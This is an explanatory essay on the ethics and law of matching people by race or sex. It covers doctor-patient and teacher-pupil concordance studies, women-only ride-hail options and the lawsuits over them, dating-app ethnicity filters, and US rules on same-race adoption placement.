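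That conclusion defends the patients who ask under Rule A, but it is a much weaker defence of an organisation that runs a matching system. A household chooses one home and cannot control the pattern across the city. The advisory firm sets all 100 pairings at once, can count the ones that cross racial lines, and can change the default, so it is responsible for the overall pattern in a way that no client is. The clinic has some of this responsibility too, and if requests grew until Black patients saw only Black doctors, it would have a reason to look for the cause.

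Separation can also benefit people who would otherwise be isolated, so its harm depends on who wants it and what people lose by it. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court found that state-imposed segregation deprived Black children of benefits they would have had in integrated schools. The Black advisers at the firm similarly lose the chance to build relationships with four-fifths of its clients.

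### Whether someone can claim a match

A patient may be allowed to ask for a match without being owed one. Moreau compares two situations a Muslim employee might face. In one, her employer makes her work during prayers, and in the other, she fails to raise enough money online for a pilgrimage. Moreau thinks the employer denies the woman a freedom she has a right to, while the cost of the pilgrimage is her own responsibility. Hellman replies that Moreau's test does not distinguish the two cases, because both burdens come from the woman's religion.

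A Black patient who has avoided clinics since a doctor dismissed her pain because of a racial stereotype has a strong claim to a Black doctor, because other people's assumptions have harmed her. A patient who enjoys talking to someone from a similar background has a weaker claim. Even the strong claim has limits if the clinic has only two Black doctors and other patients need them too, so it is best understood as a claim that the clinic make a reasonable effort to arrange a match.

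In 1972 the National Association of Black Social Workers said that white families should never adopt Black children, arguing that these children would not form a strong racial identity or learn to survive in a racist society. In 1991 it added that even the most loving and skilled white parent would do them irreparable harm.

Most philosophers who take racial identity seriously have not gone this far. Fogg-Davis's *The Ethics of Transracial Adoption* (2002) rejects both matching by race and ignoring race. It argues that children need to learn "racial navigation", which means dealing with the racial labels others give them while working out for themselves what race will mean in their lives. Sally Haslanger, the white adoptive mother of two Black children, describes racial identity in "You Mixed?" (2005) as a kind of internal map that guides a person through a society that marks them as belonging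 to a race. Raising her children changed her own map so much that she no longer thought of her racial identity as simply white.

If they are right, a Black child has a claim to adults who will help with this, and an agency should look for families who can. Shared race is some evidence that a family can help, but it doesn't guarantee it, and families of other races may be able to help too. An older child can also ask for a Black family, much as a patient asks under Rule A. An infant cannot ask, so an agency that gives same-race families priority for infants is applying a default, as the advisory firm does. The important difference from Rule B is that the agency intends its default to help a group with lower standing. It still has to show that the child benefits.

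## Whether better outcomes justify a match

One defence of matching is that if pairs who share a race do better than pairs who don't, a tool meant to produce good results should use shared race to choose pairs. Adoption agencies can hardly place children at random, so much of the best evidence on whether such pairs do better comes from clinics and schools, where researchers have randomly assigned doctors to patients and teachers to pupils.

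### Who got which doctor

The most prominent figures come from *Physician–patient racial concordance and disparities in birthing mortality for newborns* (Greenwood, Hardeman and colleagues, 2020), which examined 1.8 million hospital births in Florida between 1992 and 2015. About 0.3 per cent of white babies died before leaving hospital, whatever their doctor's race. Among Black babies, the rate was 0.9 per cent under white doctors and 0.4 per cent under Black doctors. Adjusting for insurance, the 65 most common diagnoses, and differences between hospitals and between individual doctors cut the advantage of having a Black doctor from 0.49 percentage points to 0.13, which is still about a sixth of the death rate for Black newborns. The researchers found no similar effect for mothers, and warned that they might have missed some other factor. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited the study in her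 dissent in the Harvard case.

Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, identified such a factor. They obtained the same records, reproduced the original result, and noticed that none of the 65 diagnoses indicated a birth weight below 1,500 grams. In 2007, 3.3 per cent of Black newborns in the United States weighed less than that, but they accounted for 81 per cent of Black newborn deaths. Hospitals record the condition under 30 codes, none of them common enough to be among the 65.

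In Florida, 3.4 per cent of the Black newborns treated by white doctors had a very low birth weight, against 1.4 per cent of those treated by Black doctors. Very low birth weight raised a baby's risk of death by about 18 percentage points, so this difference alone would produce a gap in death rates of about 0.35 points (18 × 0.0195), most of the original half-point. When Borjas and VerBruggen replaced the 65 diagnoses with a single variable for very low birth weight, the fully adjusted advantage of having a Black doctor fell to 0.03 points, which chance could easily explain.

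Controlling for a baby's health can hide a real effect. If Black doctors were better at preventing infections, for example, comparing only babies with the same infections would miss that benefit. This objection does not apply to birth weight, which is fixed before the newborn's doctor takes over. But the new estimate is imprecise and is compatible with no benefit, slight harm, or a benefit of up to about 0.11 points, nearly as large as the original figure. In *Are Black Newborns More Likely to Survive With Black Doctors*, Borjas and VerBruggen accept that their results do not end the wider debate about racial matching.

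Matching software could easily repeat the error of leaving out birth weight. A program trained on the Florida records without birth weights would learn to score Black doctors higher for Black newborns. A hospital that followed those scores might steer the smallest Black babies away from the doctors who usually treat such babies, because those doctors' patients die more often.

### Random assignment

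Random assignment avoids this problem because nobody decides which doctor sees the sicker patients. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, recruited 1,374 men, nearly all of them Black, at barbershops and flea markets around Oakland, California, and offered each man a free health check and $50 for attending. Of these, 637 Black men completed the study. A computer assigned each man to a Black or non-Black doctor from a team of 14 male doctors, six of them Black. The researchers did not tell the doctors or the patients that they were randomising by race. Each man saw his doctor's photograph on a tablet and chose which services he wanted. He then met the doctor and could change his choices.

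The table shows how many men accepted each service after meeting a non-Black doctor, and how much higher acceptance was with a Black doctor, both before and after the meeting.

| Service | Accepted with a non-Black doctor (%) | Difference with a Black doctor, before meeting (points) | Difference with a Black doctor, after meeting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72 | 2.5 | 10.7 |
| Body mass index | 60 | 2.3 | 16.1 |
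| Diabetes test | 42 | 5.0 | 20.4 |
| Cholesterol test | 36 | 1.0 | 25.6 |
| Flu vaccine (unpaid) | 18 | −0.9 | 10.0 |

The photographs made no significant difference, so the men do not seem to have been avoiding non-Black doctors. The gap appeared during the meeting and was clearest for services that involved a needle or a finger prick. Across the four screening tests, having a Black doctor raised uptake by 18 percentage points. To check whether a few unusual doctors could explain the gap, the researchers recalculated it for all 3,003 ways of labelling six of the 14 doctors as Black. Only 3.6 per cent of these labellings produced a gap as large as the real one. The differences for blood pressure and body mass index did not pass the same check.

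The experiment has a stronger design than City Journal's *Disastrous Push to Resegregate Health Care* suggests when it calls the experiment "fatally flawed", but it has clear limits. It compared a handful of doctors who had volunteered to work Saturdays, each of whom met his patients once. It measured whether men accepted tests, not whether they became healthier. The researchers estimated that Black doctors could close 19 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in deaths from heart disease and stroke, but this assumes that everyone with a bad result gets the right treatment.

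Other medical research also supports matching more clearly for patients' experience of care than for their health. *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard* cites a report, *Ending Unequal Treatment*, which concluded that minority patients generally have better health outcomes with providers of their own race or ethnicity. But a 2026 systematic review, *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health*, found the most consistent evidence for trust, communication and satisfaction, and less for clinical results. Much of the research it covered was observational.

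The best evidence from schools comes from Tennessee's Project STAR, a class-size experiment that began in 1986 and randomly assigned young children and their teachers to small or regular classes within each school. *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers* (Gershenson, Hart and colleagues, 2022) followed the experiment's 4,064 Black pupils into adulthood. Some pupils had changed classes or left after the first year, so the study based its estimates on the teachers each child would have had under the original assignment.

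Black pupils who had at least one Black teacher by third grade were 6 percentage points more likely to enrol in college, against a base rate of 31 per cent. Nearly all the increase was in two-year colleges, and the researchers found no clear gain in degrees. The pupils also seemed about 9 points more likely to finish high school, but this figure is much less reliable because graduation records were missing for 63 per cent of Black pupils, and having a Black teacher made a record more likely to exist.

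The researchers then looked at about 106,000 Black pupils in North Carolina, where pupils were not assigned to classes at random. They compared year groups at the same school that had different shares of Black teachers. When the share rose by ten percentage points, the dropout rate among persistently poor Black boys fell by about 0.9 points, from a base of 18 per cent. Girls' dropout rates did not change. This supports the Tennessee result, though the benefit went mainly to persistently poor boys and not to Black children in general.

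### What an average says about one pair

A match feature applies an average to particular pairs. The maths results from Tennessee show how much detail this loses. In their first year in the experiment, Black pupils with a Black teacher scored about 5 points higher than Black schoolmates with a white teacher. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores were spread, was about 40 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen Black pupil with a Black teacher outscores one with a white teacher is:

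Φ(5 / (40 × √2)) ≈ 0.535

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the teacher's race made no difference, the answer would be 0.5.

That calculation includes all the differences between pupils, which a school cannot change by choosing a teacher, but the school needs to know which of two teachers would help this child more. Suppose the amount by which teachers raise scores has a standard deviation of 6 points within each race. A randomly chosen Black teacher would then be better for a Black pupil than a randomly chosen white teacher about 72 per cent of the time. So race is a useful clue for a school that knows nothing else about its teachers, but choosing by race would still pick the worse teacher more than a quarter of the time. Most schools know much more about their teachers, including how each one's past pupils have done.

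The college figures are similar. If having a Black teacher never discouraged anyone from going to college, it changed the outcome for about six in every hundred Black pupils, and the study doesn't show how to identify those six in advance.

An average is a better guide to individual doctors when the effect is large. In the Oakland study, race accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation between doctors in how far they raised demand for the more invasive services, far more than any other characteristic the researchers measured. But more than half the variation had other causes, and a clinic that assigned doctors by race would ignore those causes.

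### What lies behind the match

Shared race can make a patient more likely to accept a cholesterol test only by changing something in the meeting, such as how freely he talks or how much he believes the doctor. Alsan and colleagues found signs of both. Men with Black doctors seemed more likely to raise health concerns beyond the tests on offer, though this estimate was imprecise. Having a Black doctor also had a larger effect on uptake of the invasive services among men who distrusted doctors. The effect was about 14 percentage points larger among the 50 men who said they would not trust a doctor at all to make decisions for them than among men who trusted doctors completely.

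A clinic can measure distrust directly, as the researchers did with a questionnaire before the appointment. It could ask every patient the same questions and send distrustful patients to doctors who have done well with such patients, regardless of the race of doctor or patient. Whether they share a language is even easier to record. Matching on distrust would reach a distrustful white man whom a race match would overlook, and it would not assign one of the few Black doctors to a Black patient who is comfortable with anyone.

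It is hard to find a measure that works in place of race. Alsan and colleagues checked whether the doctors' years of experience, medical school, specialism or familiarity with Black patients explained the results. Race alone explained 45 per cent of the variation between doctors, and adding all four raised this only to 52 per cent. Matching doctors and patients by age or education did not help either, though the researchers had not assigned those matches at random. The doctors' own opinions were no better a guide, since three-quarters of the non-Black doctors said they could persuade Black men to have tests they had refused, compared with half of the Black doctors. A clinic would therefore have to use each doctor's actual results.

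Sometimes shared race itself may help. Gershenson and colleagues suggest that a Black teacher can show a child who knows few Black graduates that college is possible. In North Carolina, the share of Black male teachers affected poor Black boys' college plans more than three times as much as the share of Black female teachers did, which fits this explanation. A white teacher can learn to teach Black pupils better but cannot be that kind of example. Even so, the school doesn't need a match feature, because pupils may benefit from Black teachers elsewhere in the school, and Gershenson and colleagues note that counsellors, principals and local business leaders could also serve as role models.

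This makes the studies better evidence for hiring more Black teachers and doctors than for pairing people by race, but even the case for hiring needs further argument. *Further evidence on role models* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports the Tennessee findings but says they do not justify any particular set of policies.

### When ignoring the match does harm

Defenders of matching can reply that this caution harms patients. If the Oakland result holds elsewhere, a clinic that ignores race will leave some Black men with undiagnosed diabetes who would have agreed to a test from a Black doctor. A small average effect doesn't weaken this reply much. An advantage of 0.13 percentage points for newborns, if it were real, would prevent one death for every 770 Black babies, and doctors routinely adopt treatments with smaller benefits. The clinic's search for a better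 measure of trust is also little comfort to a patient in the meantime.

The reply is strongest when a matching doctor is free and the clinic has no better basis for choosing a doctor. Nationally, though, matching can help few additional patients because there are too few Black doctors. Alsan and colleagues report that about 13 per cent of Americans but only 4 per cent of doctors are Black. If all doctors had equally many patients and Black doctors saw only Black patients, they could treat about 31 per cent of Black patients (4/13). In a national survey, 26 per cent of Black respondents already had a Black doctor, so perfect matching would add about five percentage points, and every Black doctor would have to give up all other patients. *Impact of Physician Practice Racial Composition on Patient Demographics* likewise concludes that there are too few doctors from underrepresented groups for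 matching to be workable in the short term.

The argument from results also supports matches that its defenders would reject. In Tennessee, white pupils scored about 7 points lower in maths with a Black teacher, and the statistical evidence for this was slightly stronger than for the gain among Black pupils. If better results are enough to justify a match, a school could assign white children to white teachers. A defender can point out that the researchers found no lasting harm to white pupils' chances of college, whereas Black pupils' gains lasted. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it depends on a judgement about which gains matter most and for whom, and predicting results cannot settle that.

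The pension case *Manhart* showed that accuracy is not a sufficient defence in American law. A study of 14 doctors, or an estimated effect from Florida that may be zero, would be weak support for a hospital that has to satisfy strict scrutiny.

### What a substitute would have to achieve

Under strict scrutiny, a court asks whether a workable race-neutral policy would serve the goal about as well. In Oakland, 36 per cent of men accepted the cholesterol test with a non-Black doctor, and about 62 per cent did with a Black doctor. If training in how to talk to wary patients raised the first figure to 50 per cent, it would close slightly more than half of the gap. The clinic would then have to justify a racial match by the remaining 12 points, which would be harder. If the training did nothing, the case for the match would be stronger than before.

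In the same experiment, the researchers randomly offered some men $5 or $10 to have a flu vaccine. Either payment raised the share who had it by about 22 percentage points, more than twice the effect of a Black doctor. Black doctors still persuaded about a quarter of the men who had turned down both the money and the vaccine, and the researchers did not test payments for the other services. But a clinic that could choose only one way to get more men vaccinated would have done better to pay them than to match them with Black doctors.

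A substitute for matching is inadequate if it improves the average outcome but misses the people who gain most from the match. A programme that persuaded only men who already trusted doctors could raise overall uptake without helping the most distrustful. The clinic also has to be sure that its new measure of trust isn't a proxy for race. A real measure of trust should predict who accepts a test among Black patients and among white patients separately. If it predicts acceptance only when the clinic pools the two groups, it is probably a proxy.

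KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. Those tools generally use the patient's own race, not a match between two people, but removing either calls for caution. Lima and colleagues point to research on cancer risk in which including demographic information corrected for past underdiagnosis of minority patients and improved their access to screening. A hospital that drops a race match should therefore keep its race records and compare each group's results before and after the change.

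## Acting on other people's preferences

A hospital that removes race from its scoring will still have patients who ask for a doctor of their own race. An organisation that acts on such requests can say that it has no preference of its own and only gives people what they want. The strength of that defence depends on why people want the match and how much the organisation does to turn their wishes into a rule.

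### Reaction qualifications

An advisory firm that prefers white advisers because white clients trust them more is relying on a reaction qualification, which depends on how other people respond to the worker. In 1983 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer contrasted these with technical qualifications, such as being able to write code. A shop may sell less if its assistant has a tattooed face, although the tattoo doesn't affect how well the assistant can count change. A rape crisis centre may find that women talk more freely to a female counsellor than to a man with the same training.

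Employers can't entirely ignore how people react to their staff. A comedian's job is to make people laugh, and a counsellor can't help people who won't talk to them. But if every reaction counted, a shop with racist customers would have a good reason to hire only white staff. Philosophers, including Andrew Mason in a 2017 article on discrimination by appearance, have therefore tried to work out which reactions an employer may take into account.

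The most obvious test excludes reactions that rest on prejudice. It rules out acting on the racist customers' preferences but lets the crisis centre prefer women, since a survivor who cannot face talking to a man need not think less of men. However, some harmful reactions involve no prejudice. Patients in a town where every doctor has been white may feel more comfortable with a white doctor purely out of habit, and a hospital that hires to suit them will keep Black doctors out just as effectively as a hospital that despises Black doctors. A broader test excludes any reaction that would be wrong to act on, whatever the reason, including the effect on the people kept out. This gives a better answer in the hospital case, but it gives employers little guidance because they must still decide what would be wrong, which is what they wanted help with.

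Another approach is to consider what applicants could reasonably expect. Actors know that casting directors will judge their looks, while accountants don't expect employers to. But expectations come from past practice. If airlines have always hired men as pilots to please nervous passengers, women who apply may well expect to be rejected, so the approach depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable expectation.

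An employer who hires to suit customers applies their average reaction to every applicant, but a matching system can apply a preference only for the people who express it. A crisis centre with male and female counsellors can still assign men to survivors who don't mind, though the men will have less work if most survivors ask for women.

### Where private choice ends

Banks (1998), in *The Color of Desire*, argued that American adoption agencies do much more than respect parents' private wishes. Many agencies sorted children into lists by race, asked parents which race they wanted, and suggested only children from the matching list. Banks called this facilitative accommodation. It presents the choice as one about race and lets a parent avoid ever considering an individual Black child. A 1984 estimate put the number of white couples who wanted to adopt at about two million, of whom only 68,000,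 or 3.4 per cent, were willing to consider a child of another race.

Critics who attacked agencies for matching by race rarely objected when agencies sorted children by race on the parents' behalf. Banks thought courts should strike down both practices by public agencies. He accepted that the Constitution allows a tacit version, in which the agency asks nothing about race and parents consider each child individually, though they can still turn down every Black child.

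As a matter of policy, Banks wanted to go further and forbid adoptive parents from rejecting children on invidious racial grounds. He argued that racial preferences are not natural facts, because law and social policy have shaped them. However, a child may suffer in a home where the parents wanted someone else. This is a strong objection to making parents accept a child, but a much weaker one to removing the question about race from the form.

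"Intimate Discrimination", a 2009 article by Columbia law professor Elizabeth Emens, considers the same problem in sex and love. Emens was wary of the state policing anyone's choice of partner and looked instead at how law shapes who happens to meet whom. A building without a ramp, for example, keeps wheelchair users from meeting the people inside. On this approach, an institution can leave each person's choice alone and still be responsible for the set of people they choose from.

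Software can act on a preference in several ways, which involve the company to different degrees. Uber shows riders their driver's name and photograph, so a woman who doesn't want a male driver can cancel. That is her own choice, much like the parent's under Banks's tacit version. If the app adds a button for requesting women drivers, the choice is still hers, but the company has recorded every driver's sex and let riders choose by it.

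A default goes further, because the company then decides for people who have not chosen. Suppose a quarter of women would switch on a preference for women drivers, but nine in ten would leave it on if it were the default. Making it the default would then more than triple the number of requests.

A ranking learned from other people's choices can apply a preference to users who don't hold it. Suppose a dating app has 100 white users who each like one white profile in ten. Seventy of them like Black profiles at the same rate, and the other 30 always skip them. On average, a white profile gets likes from 10 per cent of users and an equally attractive Black profile from 7 per cent. If the app uses those averages to give all 100 users the same ranking, every such white profile will appear above every such Black one. Users who look only at the top of the list may never see a Black profile, including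 the 70 who would have liked some of them. Nobody asked for that result, so the company cannot defend it as respecting those 70 users' preferences.

### Women drivers for women riders

Uber first offered a women's preference option in Saudi Arabia in 2019, after the country let women drive, and later extended it to dozens of other countries. It delayed the feature in the United States because it feared lawsuits. Lyft, its main American rival, launched Women+ Connect in 2023, which pairs women and nonbinary riders with women and nonbinary drivers. Uber began testing Women Preferences in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit in August 2025. Olson (2026) reports in *Women-only option for Uber goes nationwide in U.S* that Uber opened the feature nationwide on 9 March 2026.

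A woman can ask for a woman driver when she orders a ride, reserve one in advance, or turn on a setting that raises her chances of getting one. Women drivers can ask for trips with women riders and turn that setting off at any time. Men have no equivalent options. According to Courthouse News' *Ride-hailing companies sued over gender preference programs* (2025), both companies stress that they don't guarantee the preference, so a woman who asks may still get a male driver.

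In November 2025 male drivers filed proposed class actions against both companies in San Francisco. Federal law offered them little, because its ban on discrimination in public accommodations doesn't cover sex, and Title VII protects employees, whereas California treats app-based drivers as contractors. The drivers relied instead on California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate by sex and sets minimum damages of $4,000 for each offence, whatever the loss. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act*, the case against Uber, Almond and Ruud (2025) argued that good motives are no defence, citing a 1985 ruling in which the California Supreme Court found "ladies' day" discounts unlawful.

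They also argued that women drivers can reach every passenger while men can reach only the half who are male. Taken literally, this exaggerates the loss. Suppose 100 men and 100 women order rides, and 80 per cent of drivers are men, roughly Uber's real proportion. Without the feature, men would drive 160 of the trips and women 40. Now suppose 25 of the female riders ask for and get a woman driver, and Uber divides the other 175 trips as before. Men then drive 140 trips and women 60, so the men lose an eighth of their work. The men would lose half only if all 100 female riders asked for and got a woman driver, and each woman driver would then have to make six trips for every one a man made.

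Male drivers' loss also depends on how busy drivers are. If every driver already has as many trips as they can handle, women drivers will carry more women and fewer men, and male drivers will make as many trips as before. The setting for women drivers also gives male drivers some trips back, since the male passengers women drivers avoid need another driver. But in quiet hours, when drivers compete for passengers, the loss to male drivers could be substantial.

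No court decided whether any of this was unlawful. When they joined the apps, the drivers had agreed to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026) reports that Judge Jeffrey Ross sent both cases to arbitration in May 2026. The drivers said this left them unable to seek relief for the whole class and asked the judge to dismiss the suits. He did so around 1 September without prejudice, so the drivers may bring the claims again. The companies' victory, as Gilbert (2026) presented it in *Uber and Lyft defeat male drivers’ reverse discrimination class action*, concerned only where and how the drivers could pursue their claims.

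*Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say* (Kim, 2026) reports that male passengers filed their own proposed class action against Uber on 6 April 2026. The press has reported no ruling. Their loss differs from the drivers' because they miss an option and perhaps wait longer. If 40 per cent of women drivers chose to carry only women, a male passenger would lose access to 8 per cent of all drivers.

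### What a court would have had to decide

The text of the Unruh Act has no exception for matching riders with drivers. According to lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women's Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim* (2026), a business may still justify treating men and women differently by pointing to a compelling interest that the law recognises, and a court would ask whether something less restrictive could protect women equally well. The companies could also have cited Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that made drivers contractors. It gives drivers a remedy when a company discriminates in refusing them a contract, ending it or deactivating them, and the companies could have argued that this wording doesn't cover a driver who keeps his contract but receives fewer trips.

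Women who say Uber drivers assaulted them have argued the reverse, that the company should have offered the option sooner. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let some of them claim that the app was defective without it. The same order dismissed a claim that Uber should have programmed its matching algorithm to block risky pairings. The judge compared the algorithm to a taxi dispatcher, who provides a service, whereas a gender option would let riders filter the algorithm's results. The ruling concerned product liability, not discrimination, but it draws much the same distinction between a user's filter and the company's own ranking.

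In February 2026, a federal jury in Arizona awarded $8.5 million to Jaylynn Dean, one of the women who made the claim about the missing option. FindLaw reports that the jury held Uber responsible because the driver had acted as its apparent agent, but rejected her separate claims of negligence and defective design. The verdict therefore gave no support to the idea that a company must offer the option. If a court holds the option illegal, that idea will be very hard to defend, since a company can hardly be at fault for obeying the law.

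### Safety and stereotype

Uber counted 2,717 reports of serious sexual assault on American trips in 2021 and 2022, or about one for every million trips. TIME reports that the driver was the accused in 68 per cent of them. Celeste Juarez, a passenger, told the magazine that she uses the women's option all the time because male drivers have often made her uncomfortable, especially after nights out. Such experiences may never appear in a count of serious assaults. Juarez's preference does not count as prejudice under the test, because it rests on her own experience and not on contempt for men.

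The drivers respond that the policy "reinforces the gender stereotype that men are more dangerous than women". Hans Ruud had completed over 13,700 trips with a five-star rating, and Andre Almond over 3,300 with a rating of 4.98. Even if men commit nearly all assaults by drivers, hardly any men who drive for Uber commit one. In the pension case *Manhart*, the Supreme Court rejected the same kind of generalization from a group to its individual members under Title VII.

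A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, however. If every driver carried the same risk, someone with as many trips as Ruud would have about a 1 in 100 chance of ever being reported (13,700 × 0.68 ÷ 1,000,000). About 99 in 100 such drivers would have clean records, including many who were no safer than average. Background checks and complaint systems, which critics of the feature usually propose instead, therefore give a cautious rider little information about the man who is about to collect her. But because reports are so rare, avoiding male drivers lowers the risk on any one trip only slightly, so much of the option's benefit is peace of mind.

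Accurate statistics alone cannot justify letting women avoid male drivers, because someone could also cite crime figures to justify a button for avoiding Black drivers. Supporters of the women's option need a reason that does not also justify that button. One possible reason is that women fear a sexual threat from men in particular when a stranger is driving them in a closed car. Another, based on Moreau's argument about standing, is that women who avoid male drivers do not add to a history of treating men as inferior. The Unruh Act may rule out the second reason, because the drivers read it as protecting majorities and minorities alike.

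von Spakovsky and Perry (2025), in *Uber’s New “Women Preferences” Program Violates Civil Rights Law*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, compare the feature to taxi drivers who sped past Black people trying to hail a cab. They accept that a customer may avoid a driver because of the driver's sex, but say that a company may not do the same on her behalf. The comparison fits best where women drivers turn down male riders. Even there, a man whom every woman driver avoided would still have four-fifths of Uber's drivers to choose from, while a Black man on a street corner might watch one cab after another go by.

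Uber could lessen the unequal treatment by letting men ask for male drivers, which would also give male drivers back some of the trips they lose. But it could hardly let men ask for women without exposing women drivers to the risk that the feature is meant to reduce. Uber could also limit the preference to late-night trips near bars if its records showed that assaults cluster on those trips, though this would not help women who feel unsafe on other trips.

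### Dating apps and shared homes

People have the strongest claim to act on their own preferences when they choose a partner, but that doesn't settle what a dating app should offer them. Grindr, an app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, said in June 2020 that it would remove its ethnicity filter, while other large apps kept theirs. An ethnicity filter lets a white user exclude everyone who isn't white, but it also helps someone from a small minority find the few users who share their background.

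*An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph, 2021) simulates a dating app with and without a race filter. The simulation started with 300 users of two races, who searched for partners by whichever trait mattered most to them. Interracial couples made up 10.5 per cent of long-term couples with the filter and 18.3 per cent without it, but removing the filter also reduced the total number of couples by almost 20 per cent. For every 100 couples that formed with the filter, roughly 80 formed without it, as interracial couples rose from about 10 to 15 and same-race couples fell from about 90 to 65.

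Removing the filter also helped less when race was closely tied to other traits that users could still search by, because those traits acted as proxies for race. Steering users' norms away from considering race raised the interracial share by about 4 points with the filter in place, and by less than 3 once it was removed. These results follow from the rules the researchers wrote, including one that makes users' preferences shift with the norms around them. They show that a filter can matter a good deal under plausible assumptions, and that a company that depends on contented users has a commercial reason to keep it.

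American courts examined a similar design in the case of Roommates.com, a website for people seeking housemates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, asked what they would accept in a housemate, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Fair-housing groups sued. Federal law protects websites from liability for what their users write, but in 2008 a federal appeals court held that this protection did not cover the site's compulsory questions or the sorting based on them. It did cover an open comment box. The company could therefore be sued over choices it had structured but not over preferences that users volunteered, a distinction close to the one Banks drew between explicit and tacit accommodation.

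The company still won in 2012, when the same court held that the Fair Housing Act does not cover people's choice of whom to share their home with, partly because covering it might violate the freedom to choose one's close relationships. Since those choices were lawful, the site could lawfully help users make them. Uber might similarly argue that a woman is free to refuse a male driver and that the app only makes this easier. But the 2012 ruling rested on the privacy of the home, and housemates do not work for the website. Uber decides which driver gets each trip, and a man who is passed over loses the fare.

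## The law on same-race placement in adoption

Unlike riders and housemates, who choose for themselves, a public agency looking for a family for a child in its care is choosing for someone who is often too young to have a view. For most of the twentieth century, American agencies routinely made that choice by race. Some began placing Black children with white families in the 1960s, and the National Association of Black Social Workers condemned the practice. It argued that the placements affected children's identity and their ability to cope with racism. In its 1972 statement, it also called the movement of children into white homes a threat to the Black family and blamed agencies for never having looked seriously for Black adopters.

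Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor, made the best-known case against this position in a 1991 article. She argued that agencies kept Black children in foster care for months or years while searching for a Black family, even when white families were willing to adopt them, and that the delay harmed the children more than a white home would. She also pointed out that American law forbade the state to act on racial presumptions in almost every other area.

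The GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reported that minority children made up over 60 per cent of those in foster care in 1994 and waited twice as long as others for a permanent home (GAO 1998). It thought the common practice of racial matching might be part of the reason. Congress legislated on both racial matching and the recruitment of Black families.

### The 1994 Act

The Multiethnic Placement Act of 1994 barred agencies that received federal money from "categorically" refusing anyone the chance to adopt or foster "solely" because of race, and from delaying or denying a child's placement solely for that reason. But it let them consider a child's racial and cultural background, and the would-be parents' ability to meet the needs of a child from that background, as one factor among several. It also required states to recruit families who reflected the racial make-up of the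 children waiting.

The federal health department's *Policy Guidance on the Use of Race, Color or National Origin* (HHS, 1995) identified practices in some states that were now illegal. These states had set periods during which caseworkers could search only for same-race families, ranked families in order of racial preference, or made caseworkers write a special justification for a mixed placement. An agency could still ask whether a particular family would support a particular child's racial identity and help the child cope with discrimination, but it couldn't infer the answer from the family's race. The department doubted that infants had yet formed ties to a racial community that a placement might disrupt.

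The guidance also cited *Palmore* for the rule that strict scrutiny applies to racial placement policies, and stated that the only compelling interest in such cases is the best interests of the child who needs a home. The social workers' argument about the community therefore could not justify holding back a child's placement for the sake of Black families in general.

### What Congress removed in 1996

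Some people read the 1994 Act as permission to take race into account routinely. Congress responded in 1996 with section 1808 of the Small Business Job Protection Act, which repealed the sentence that let agencies treat race as a factor. Section 1808 also deleted "categorically" and "solely" from the 1994 Act's prohibitions. Before that change, an agency could defend itself by showing that its policy was not a complete ban, or that it had another reason for turning a family down.

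The law now forbids an agency to deny anyone the chance to adopt or foster because of that person's race "or of the child", and forbids it to delay or deny a placement because of the race of either. Because section 1808 covers the child's race too, it is no defence for an agency that refuses to match a white couple with a Black child to say that it would have let them adopt a white child. The agency would be admitting that the child's race decided the matter.

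Federal officials set out the new position in the memo *Interethnic Adoption Provisions of the Small Business Job Protection Act of 1996* (Hayashi and Golden, 1997). They wrote that a worker may consider race only because of the circumstances of an individual case, and that such cases would be rare. Their example was an older child who refuses to live with a family of a particular race. In some states older children must consent to their own adoption. The officials told workers to take the child's view seriously, but said they might counsel the child and should not rule out suitable families of that race.

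Under later federal guidance, an agency may not use race to break a tie between two acceptable families, or honour a birth parent's request for adopters of a particular race. It may consider the adopters' own racial preferences, which the 1995 guidance let agencies discuss and weigh. The law therefore lets agencies act on the racial preferences of adopters, and sometimes of the child, but not those of birth parents or caseworkers. Banks's objection to agencies that sort children to suit adopters applies fully to the exception for adopters.

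The department also gave states a voluntary checklist, Campanelli and Horn's *Internal Evaluation Instrument*. It asked agencies how they made sure that people who wanted to adopt across racial lines did not face extra questions, courses, home visits or written plans. It also asked whether staff routinely counted a same-race family as a strength or gave it preferential treatment, as the ten-point bonus in the earlier foster-care example does.

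The use of culture in placement decisions is harder to police than the use of race. A child who speaks only Spanish may need a family that speaks Spanish. Campanelli and Horn accepted that such needs can matter, but warned agencies against using culture as a proxy for race.

### Hamilton County, Ohio

The 1996 law enforces these rules with financial penalties. Hayashi and Golden estimated that these could range from under $1,000 to more than $3.6 million a quarter, depending on the size of the state and how often it broke the rules, and could reach $7 million to $10 million in some states if violations continued.

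The best-documented penalty arose in Hamilton County, which includes Cincinnati. A county social worker sued in 1999, alleging that the county systematically kept Black foster children from being adopted by white foster parents who had raised them. HHS Office for Civil Rights (2003) investigated, read the minutes of the weekly meetings where staff chose families, and concluded that the county had repeatedly tried to remove Black children from white foster families they were closely attached to. The county had also required white applicants for Black children to write a "transracial plan", and had turned some down because of the racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

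That last practice is an indirect match rule, since it compares the child's race with that of the neighbours. Ohio had encouraged it by telling agencies, from 1996, to assess the racial composition of the area where such applicants lived, and the state's form for doing so remained in use until September 2000. One state employee was responsible for monitoring compliance in 88 counties and 253 private agencies.

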